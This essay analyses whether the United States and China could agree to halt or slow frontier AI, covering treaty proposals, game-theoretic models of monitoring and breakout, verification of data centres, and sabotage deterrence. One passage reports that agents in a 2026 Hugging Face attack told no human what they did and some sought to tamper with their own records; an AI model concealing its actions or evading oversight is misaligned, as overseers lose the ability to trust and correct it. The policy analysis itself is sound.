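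Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, they would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴-operation limit, which would give inspectors a reasonable chance of finding a secret project before it finished.

That protection would disappear if AI research continued as usual. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. After four years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days. The treaty therefore also bans research that would lead to more capable general AI or make the rules harder to verify, but exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers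 and rely on whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governed the agreement. Other countries would join, partly to get AI chips for permitted uses. The coalition would apply export controls and sanctions to countries that refused, and would disrupt their projects if nothing else worked. Scher and colleagues think global enforcement is essential, because if only the United States and China halted, another country would probably catch up with today's frontier within a couple of years.

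Both countries would avoid the dangers of the race and could keep using their existing models. But Scher and colleagues expect that industry and financial markets would suffer losses, inspections could leak secrets, and the American technological lead would end. American companies could no longer use their extra chips to build better models.

Beijing would welcome an equal seat on the council and an equal limit on training. But the limit is below what it took to train several existing models, so China couldn't use new training runs to catch up with the best American systems already in use. The ban on research would stop Chinese companies from developing the more efficient methods that have helped them keep pace with fewer chips. Beijing would also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

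Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They believe both would change their minds if leaders understood the danger, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough. On Gan's scale, a 10 percent chance isn't enough for a government that expects to get half the control and would give it up forever by accepting a halt. That government would have to value survival at 15 or more, nearly four times as much as full control, whereas Gan values it at 1. A government may well value survival that highly, but the argument depends on its doing so as well as on the 10 percent.

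### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a deal that slows development without stopping it for decades. Its *AI 2040* presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the reasoning as follows: people can't prevent superintelligence, but they can slow it down until the world is ready.

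In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a deal that the two countries make in 2029. First, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. From 2030 to 2035, the agreement limits AI to about the level of the best human experts. A full pause follows while researchers work on safety, and development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040.

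The deal also makes each country's AI vulnerable to the other, so that either could stop the other if it broke the limits. One version would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

Both countries could benefit economically from Plan A, because they would keep improving AI for several years and put it to use. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced an interview about the plan, describe economic growth roughly doubling every year during the slowdown. If they are right, Plan A would cost far less than the MIRI halt. But their forecast depends on AI reaching the level of top experts soon and on companies adopting it very quickly, so a government that doubts either would expect smaller benefits.

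Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, calls Plan A an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions, according to a summary of his interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that level of danger, Gan's payoffs leave room for a deal even if each country is certain it would win. The plan is clearly a good deal to someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate, but neither government has said that it shares it.

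The transparency rule would hurt the United States much more than China. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea but says it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead. Its author, who works at the AI evaluator METR, expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. China would gain access to American methods, but the Party would have to open its own laboratories and keep some of the country's most valuable computers abroad. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that slowing America down could be reason enough for Beijing to sign. If Washington thought so too, it would ask for something in return.

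Other critics doubt that the terms are complete or workable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to watch and destroy computing power but contains no real procedures for making decisions. Without those procedures, neither government can know who could block a restart, so neither can judge what a restart is worth to it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first during a false alarm.

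### Why the end of a deal affects the beginning

A government will be more willing to stop developing AI if it expects to share in the benefits later. The table shows how much this matters on Gan's scale if a halt carries a total 2 percent chance of disaster and control after a restart is worth half as much as control today. The figures for the losses from pausing and racing are Gan's.

| Share of control expected from a race | What follows the halt | Halt is better if a race has a chance of disaster above |
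|---|---|---|
| 50% | No restart | 47% |
| 50% | A restart that brings 20% of the control | 34% |
| 50% | A restart that brings 50% | 15% |
| 80% | No restart | 62% |
| 80% | A restart that brings 50% | 39% |
| 80% | A restart that brings 80% | 25% |

A country that expects an even race would need to see a 47 percent chance of disaster to accept a permanent halt, but only a 15 percent chance if it expected the halt to end with a fair restart. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the prospect of a fair restart lowers the threshold as long as the government puts some value on AI's later benefits.

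Finke compares seven ways to decide when a limit should end. A fixed date is easy to verify and has worked in other treaties, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to rush ahead. Waiting for enough progress in safety research would tie the limit more closely to the danger, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as enough, and they might disagree most when one of them wanted to restart. Making the end of the limit depend on a joint AI project could give a country a veto if the project required its participation.

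Past treaties offer little guidance on when a limit should end. Finke finds that none of the arms control and environmental agreements in his survey defines what it would have to achieve before it could end. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

He recommends that the limit initially last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

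America's seven-month lead makes these choices harder. Finke thinks a larger lead would let the leading country insist on conditions that depend on the actual danger, even if they were difficult to verify. But if China restarted first, a long argument over whether AI had become safe could use up all seven months. Washington would therefore want a clear test or a quick way to withdraw.

China would probably also reach an equal ceiling within five years, so the United States would lose its lead by the end of the deal. In the table, a country that expects 80 percent of the control from a race would then agree to a halt only if it saw at least a 39 percent chance of disaster, up from 25 percent. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, a China that hoped for half the control from a race would need to see a 34 percent chance before agreeing, up from 15 percent. The terms for restarting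 are therefore part of the bargain over who wins, and leaving them vague would not resolve the disagreement.

### The case against signing anything enforceable

Some opponents would object to limits even with well-designed exit terms. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms. It warns against letting these develop into enforceable limits, because a country that keeps to them may fall behind one that doesn't.

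R Street relies on two precedents. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began to build without limits, after the other countries had spent years designing their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both open withdrawal and secret violation, since inspectors would have no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure.

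The naval case is weaker than it looks. Japan had to give two years' notice, so the treaty's limits legally bound it until the end of 1936. Congress had not funded all the ships that the naval treaties allowed, so the US Navy was also limited by its budget. Finke regards the treaty as a relative success, but it may be a better warning about unequal terms. It allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and Japan left after failing to win equality. Beijing could reject a freeze at today's shares for the same reason.

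The biological weapons case is more troubling, because a secret AI project could be just as attractive to a government as a secret weapons program. But the convention had no inspectors, so its failure doesn't show that inspection is useless. R Street is right that better algorithms are hard to detect from outside, but it goes too far in claiming that AI has nothing like tonnage. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Even Friedman, who rejects Plan A, accepts that large data centres and advanced chip factories are comparatively easy to observe.

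R Street's argument is mainly about whether China would keep its promises, which depends on how well each side could detect a breach. It doesn't show that either country would rather race than accept limits that both obeyed. A country would also gain much more by cheating on a halt than on a testing requirement, so the objection is stronger against a halt.

The ratings below are judgments about whether each government would think the terms left it better off if both sides complied, given the beliefs it appears to hold in December 2026.

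| Terms | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel domestic measures | Likely: it keeps full control of its own policy | Likely: it already regulates AI and keeps its own rules |
| Joint action against misuse; shared tests | Likely: it proposed cooperation on non-state threats, but would withhold sensitive tests | Likely for warnings and general methods; unlikely if the terms restrict open weights |
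| Testing duties above a threshold | Disputed: it delays some models in practice but rejects mandatory licensing | Likely: its companies already test models, if Chinese agencies remain in charge |
| Pacing | Disputed: Bessent blames China for the lack of a pause, while Trump opposes controls on SI | Disputed: it would gain from American caution but fears containment |
| Halt before superintelligence | Unlikely: it would lose the use of its lead in chips and much of its planned growth | Unlikely: it would have to accept inspectors and stop trying to catch up |
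| Plan A | Unlikely: it would have to share its companies' most valuable research | Disputed: it would gain American methods but expose its laboratories and data centres |

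## Would a deal both prefer survive the chance to cheat?

A deal can leave both countries better off than a race and still fail, because each may do even better by secretly advancing while the other keeps to the agreement, which is called a breakout. Monitoring makes a breakout less tempting, but it costs money and can expose secrets, which reduces the gain from the deal.

### How much monitoring would a pause need?

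In *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and its rival never responds, the cheater gains full control over the most powerful AI but takes the full deduction for racing and faces a 20 percent chance of disaster, so it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The country that kept pausing may survive but controls nothing, so it gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

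These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. Gan therefore adds inspectors, who uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. The other country has a response window of w months before it loses its strategic position. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e<sup>−mw</sup>. If they find something, the other country restarts its own program and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting longer would bring only 0.6.

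A country that considers cheating is choosing between a certain 2.5 and a gamble on 3.2 or 1.0. It keeps to the deal if

1.0 + 2.2e<sup>−mw</sup> ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least

ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a response window of 12 months, this comes to about 0.032 findings a month.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the inspectors. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times the number of findings a month, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Deterrence needs fewer than that, so the pause can hold, but the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each country 0.86, more than half of its gain from not racing.

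At this rate, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout within the year. That is enough to deter one in this model, because a country gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered. A worried government may still find this inadequate, because a rival that misjudged the odds and broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month and reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, over three times the entire gain from the pause.

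### Which promises can the other side believe?

In an even race with a 40 percent chance of disaster, any US share of control between 8 and 92 percent leaves both countries better off than racing. Far fewer of those deals would last, because a country with a small share gains little from the deal and so is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspectors. Gan doesn't vary the split, but the same formulas show that with a 12-month window, only deals with a US share between about 43 and 57 percent can hold. In the rest of the 8 to 92 percent range, both countries would still prefer the deal to a race, but at least one would refuse to pay for enough monitoring to enforce it.

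Suppose both governments instead expect the United States to gain 80 percent of the control in a race. A pause that preserved those shares would be worth 1.42 to China, compared with 0.28 for a race, so China would have good reason to sign. But a successful breakout would bring it 3.2. The United States would need a response window of about 22 months, instead of 12, to deter a breakout with the amount of monitoring China would accept.

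Washington would therefore be right to doubt China's promise, even if China sincerely preferred the deal to a race. With these payoffs, the pause can hold only if China gets about 30 to 45 percent of the control. A freeze that locks in a large American lead gives China the most to gain by cheating, even though its terms would seem best for Washington if China complied.

### Why is a pause harder to protect as time passes?

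During a pause, companies could stop building better models but keep installing chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts a secret project late in the pause has more computing power than one that starts early, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
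|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring. Racing and the monitored deal are worth the same at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. That catch-up time is 0.383 divided by the monitoring rate they are willing to accept, 0.056 findings a month.

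Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal that the follower's catch-up time is shrinking, because neither country's models are improving. Inspectors who can find a secret project within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower would need less than nine months to catch up.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as Gan's variations show.

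| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader gets 60 percent of the control instead of half | 2.9 |
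| The follower matches the leader's computing power and relies only on its own research | Never holds |

The example pause lasts 36 months. With monitoring at half price, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because a breakout begun any later could not succeed before the planned restart.

Matched safety research helps because the follower in the example otherwise learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require both countries to do the same safety research, as long as inspectors could confirm it. As an illustration, Gan lowers the assumed chance of disaster under a pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. The pause would then be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so each country would have less reason to cheat and could pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months would be long enough.

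The last row of the table shows a problem for any deal that offers China chips. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so the chips that persuade Beijing to sign would also shorten the time Washington has to respond to a breakout. Cheaper monitoring could solve this at first, because the pause needs a window of only 3.45 months if monitoring costs half as much.

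The two countries could also limit their own new chips, because the catch-up time falls only while computing power keeps growing. That would leave companies fewer chips for their customers and make the pause more expensive. Without a change like this, the five-year pause in Plan A would last more than three years longer than the example.

### How far can we trust these dates?

The dates are no more reliable than the invented payoffs behind them. Gan also assumes that the leader's breakout would take 12 months to become decisive. If growing computing power shortens that time too, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

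In the game, the governments make one round of decisions and inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real governments could renew or renegotiate the deal, and the hope of keeping it going might make them more honest. But false alarms might lead either country to restart development over a breach that never happened.

Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But in his own simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster than the follower once it restarts. If only finishing first matters, a Chinese breakout would not be decisive in this example, and Washington could relax. If China could use a temporary lead to cause serious harm, such as by breaking into American military networks, how soon it took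 that lead would matter a great deal.

Greater danger usually makes a deal more attractive, but it can also make one harder to enforce. Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower could predict this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to restart it to be believable, and the deal can hold from then until month 10.4.

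### Can inspectors see too much?

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, but monitoring can also damage a country's security. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this danger is the main reason rivals so rarely limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, a puzzle like the one in Fearon's work on war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could have saved some of that money by agreeing to limits that kept the balance of power the same. The fear of cheating doesn't explain why such deals are rare, since a country can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

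Inspectors who visit a missile base to check for cheating can also learn how to attack it. They therefore have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learned than keep to the deal. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, so no level of inspection works, even though both countries would prefer the limits to an arms race.

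Iraq before the 2003 war is an especially clear case of a real fear of spying, because it had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide. The office that had concealed its weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein. To confirm that the programs had ended, inspectors needed to question the office's staff and search his palaces. But the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors partly to protect himself, and senior American officials took this as proof that he had weapons. In most other disputes it is harder to tell a real fear of spying from an excuse, because a government that plans to cheat will make the same complaint.

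Countries can avoid the problem by limiting things they can see from outside. The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, which are easier to disguise. Inspections might have helped, but Britain feared they would show how small its military stocks had become.

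They can also inspect less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realized that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. The American plan for one missile factory included a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

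### What would inspectors learn at a data centre?

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but spies and satellite images can't reveal whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need help from the data centre's operators to enforce a limit on training.

The evidence inspectors need is likely to be close to valuable secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so one leak could wipe out much of a seven-month American lead. Training records could reveal methods that get more out of each chip. China would worry about state data on the same computers. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with what inspectors are checking, and expect a deal to be harder when there are more of them.

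Exposing secrets through inspections could shorten a pause considerably. Suppose the exposed secrets were worth 0.5 to each country on Gan's scale, a third of what each gains from the pause. The two countries would then accept inspections that produce at most 0.037 findings a month, and the pause could hold for just under six months instead of nearly nineteen. If the secrets were worth more than 0.64, the pause could not begin.

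Some limits can be verified with much less access than others. Inspectors who count chips learn how much computing power a country has, but little about how it builds models. A ban on research into better algorithms, like the one in the MIRI draft, would require inspectors to question researchers about the ideas that companies most want to protect.

The gain from cheating also varies. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors can watch a country allowed a hundred nuclear weapons less closely than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. A testing duty could likewise survive with fairly light inspection, since a country gains little by secretly skipping a safety test. But secretly training a far better model during a halt could bring an enormous advantage.

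### Is AI beyond arms control?

Jane Vaynman has since developed the argument with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. They apply their ideas to AI in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

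In their essay, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and AI is so widespread that inspectors could hardly check it without also learning about the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

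One proposal is for leading countries and companies to form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognize, for example by requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware. This could make later agreements easier to check, but it wouldn't limit frontier AI.

The objection is strongest against a ban on military AI alone, because inspectors would have to work out what each system was for. It is weaker against a ceiling on all large training runs, because inspectors would mainly need to know how much computing power each run used. But a general ceiling also stops useful civilian models, so both countries give up more.

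Vaynman and Volpe do think cooperation is possible if a secret lead can't last long, brings only a limited advantage, and can be policed without exposing company secrets. James Fearon, in another essay for Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to expect a limited advantage. He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, in an operation it could never fully test. The rival could respond by using decoys or hiding more weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

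If Fearon is right, a breakout would be much less tempting. Suppose control over the most powerful AI is worth 2 on Gan's scale instead of 4. A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6. Neither country would gain by cheating, even without inspectors.

But the leaders of both countries would have to believe him. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection, thinks that stability depends more on what leaders expect from advanced AI than on what it can do. He adds that governments can't fully protect their AI facilities and fully reassure their rivals at the same time. A data centre hidden underground, for example, is safer from attack but harder to inspect.

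Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither country knows how far the other has got. A pause would extend that period, so it would need monitoring good enough to keep the uncertainty down. She suggests a faster and more open race instead. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners on safety.

### Can anyone check training without exposing secrets?

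Researchers have designed ways to check AI training without showing inspectors the models, but some important parts are still missing. The simplest method is to measure a data centre's electricity use, which reveals very little about the work done there. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power measurements alone leave room for a lot of hidden computing, but that there is much less room if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

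A more ambitious design uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre through its cables. The procedure has four steps:

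- The device sends the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the original data.
- The inspectors later choose some of the hashes and challenge the owner to produce the data behind them.
- A secure facility receives the data, confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the declared work.
- The inspectors learn whether the work matched the declaration, without seeing the data themselves.

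The United States and China can detect false records by checking a random sample. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

The device aims to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building through the cables, though it doesn't directly stop the run itself. It would be useless if an employee could carry a model out on a drive, so the building would also need physical monitoring. Repeating AI work exactly is also difficult, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Cankaya and colleagues leave these problems to others. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

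Another approach is to check samples of the training itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the owner records hashes of a model at many points during training. To check one section, a secure enclave (a protected part of a computer that outsiders can't read) loads the model as it was at the start of that section. It repeats the calculations and compares the results with the record, allowing for small numerical differences. The system is for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which usually takes far less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch.

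Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 can use secret keys installed at the factory to prove what software it is running. Beijing might not accept proof that depends on an American company, and Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the light in the fibre-optic cables, so each country can check the signal with its own equipment.

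None of these methods would find a data centre that a government had never declared. Intelligence agencies would have to look for it, using satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and informants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical feasibility of ways to track chips and enforce agreements, but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery within a year is enough to deter a breakout at the start of a pause. That seems achievable for a secret project with tens of thousands of chips, though nobody has tested it. The chance of discovery would fall as better algorithms let smaller projects reach the same AI capability. Inspectors could slow algorithmic progress by policing research, but they would also learn the most valuable secrets that way.

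## If there is no zone now, what could create one?

Washington and Beijing would both probably refuse a halt today, but their reasons for refusing can change. Under Gan's payoffs, if each country expects to win 80 percent of the control and sees a 15 percent chance of disaster in a race, each demands 58 percent of the control, so there is no zone. Those demands could fall with worse prospects in a race, greater fear of AI, a less harsh outcome for the loser, compensation in something other than control, or a change in the gap between the two countries.

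### Would threats of sabotage help?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that knowing this would deter both sides from seeking such dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The attack comes before the weapon exists, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after a weapon is used.

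A threat like this could create a zone by making racing less attractive. If each country expected to lose 0.27 to sabotage, about a tenth of what it hopes to gain from racing, each would accept half the control. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat to make verification easier to negotiate, since rivals who might attack over a misunderstanding have a reason to allow inspections.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to halt its AI program, because it loses the program either way. This is a good objection to deterrence, but it doesn't weaken the case for a zone. If sabotage would stop both programs anyway, both countries would do better to stop by agreement and avoid the damage.

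Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, say that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective: AI development has no clear red lines, and rivals can see little of it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later split the argument into three claims and gave a probability for each:

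- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- In that case, China does enough damage to delay American development by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney adds that China would probably have to stop racing too, because attacking American projects while building its own would invite escalation. If so, the threat would lead toward a mutual slowdown.

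Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI that designs its own successors without human researchers. They also think some ambiguity is useful, pointing out that American generals have never said exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But a vague threat is more dangerous when neither side can see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for one and attack needlessly. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger balance", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

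Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whatever doctrine governments adopt. They have a point, because a frightened government might consider sabotage even without a named doctrine. Still, a policy of threats can add to the risk. Suppose its only effect were to add 7 percentage points to the chance of a war that destroyed everything. That would be enough to open a zone, but if the talks failed, both countries would face the added risk without a deal. If their true chances of winning are even, the threat lowers the value of the race by 0.21, while an even deal would be worth 0.75 more than the race without the threat. The threat would therefore be worth making only if it produced a deal at least 22 percent of the time.

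### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

A government can also come to fear the race because it learns something new about AI. In the example above, a zone opens if both governments raise their estimate of the danger from 15 to about 22 percent, or if only one raises it to 28 percent.

Modest evidence would be enough. By Bayes' rule, an incident would justify raising the estimated probability of disaster from 15 to 22 percent if it were 1.6 times as likely in a world where the race ends in disaster as in one where it doesn't. The July attack on Hugging Face may be such an incident. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on hacking tasks, and that none of them told a human what the group was doing. At least a fifth showed interest in tampering with their own records to hide what they had done.

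American officials had worried about such failures before July. Trump called AI "the rabbit that gets away" in January 2025. In May 2026, when Trump met Xi in Beijing, Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reported that Bessent had named runaway AI and weaponization as the two risks that needed the leaders' attention. On 14 July, a week before OpenAI confirmed its role in the attack, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) already described the unofficial licensing of American models. The attack therefore can't explain the officials' worries or the licensing.

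After the attack, Washington proposed the incident channel and put runaway agents on the agenda for talks. The leaders had already agreed to the dialogue itself in May, so these two steps are the clearest sign of a change. But Washington still opposed slowing down. Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September. On 14 September, Trump told the AI executives who wanted a slowdown not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and said their stance would help China, according to the Portuguese-language report *China* (2026).

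Chinese coverage changed more noticeably. On 23 July, the Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) presented the attack mainly as good publicity, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyze it after American models declined to help. By 3 August, *Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), in the state-run Beijing Review, described the attack as exposing a gap in the governance of AI security that could no longer be ignored. On 29 August, the science ministry's newspaper asked how to detect such behavior in time and stop agents from making it worse by working together.

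China's interest in the problem was also growing before July. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 percent more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But only five of China's ten leading developers had reported any safety results with a new model in the past year. In September, when reporters asked the foreign ministry about a slowdown, its spokesperson warned against spreading threat narratives. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) concluded that month that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down".

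The incidents may have changed the governments' private estimates without changing their public positions, but there is no evidence that either government came to prefer a limit. One reason may be that an AI system that can break into a company looks useful as well as dangerous. If the attack also convinced both governments that full control was worth 5 on Gan's scale instead of 4, a zone would open only if they put the danger at 25 percent instead of 22. Each government could also decide that the other country's companies were the problem.

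### Making second place less frightening

Governments race partly because they fear what a rival would do to them if it won. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that Washington should assure Beijing that it won't use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule at home. Chinese leaders would have more room for caution if they felt secure. If they saw American AI as a threat to their survival, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner think Trump could offer this assurance more easily than most presidents because he cares less about promoting a liberal international order.

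Sharing the benefits of AI could also reduce the fear of losing, and a promise to share is more useful if it depends on a deal. Suppose a country with none of the control received benefits worth 0.6 on top of survival, and a country with half the control received half as much. If these benefits came only with a deal, both countries would accept an even split. If they came with or without a deal, the 0.6 would have to rise to about 1 for both to accept, because protecting the loser also makes racing more attractive.

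But a promise from a country that is about to become far more powerful is hard to trust, which is the same problem Fearon found with rising powers. Delaney can't imagine anything Washington could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had overwhelming superiority. He mentions building the promise into the AI itself, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he expects Washington to be reluctant to accept that limit. Chinese officials also have the fate of the Soviet Union in mind. Mark Beall recalls in Townhall that when he told a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had eventually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

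A country that could survive coming second would need fewer promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient, and treats the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a cause of the race. Mazarr likewise suggests hiding, dispersing and protecting AI facilities, and having both countries formally promise not to attack each other's. These measures are almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Hiding facilities could also make inspection harder, since inspectors would struggle to count them.

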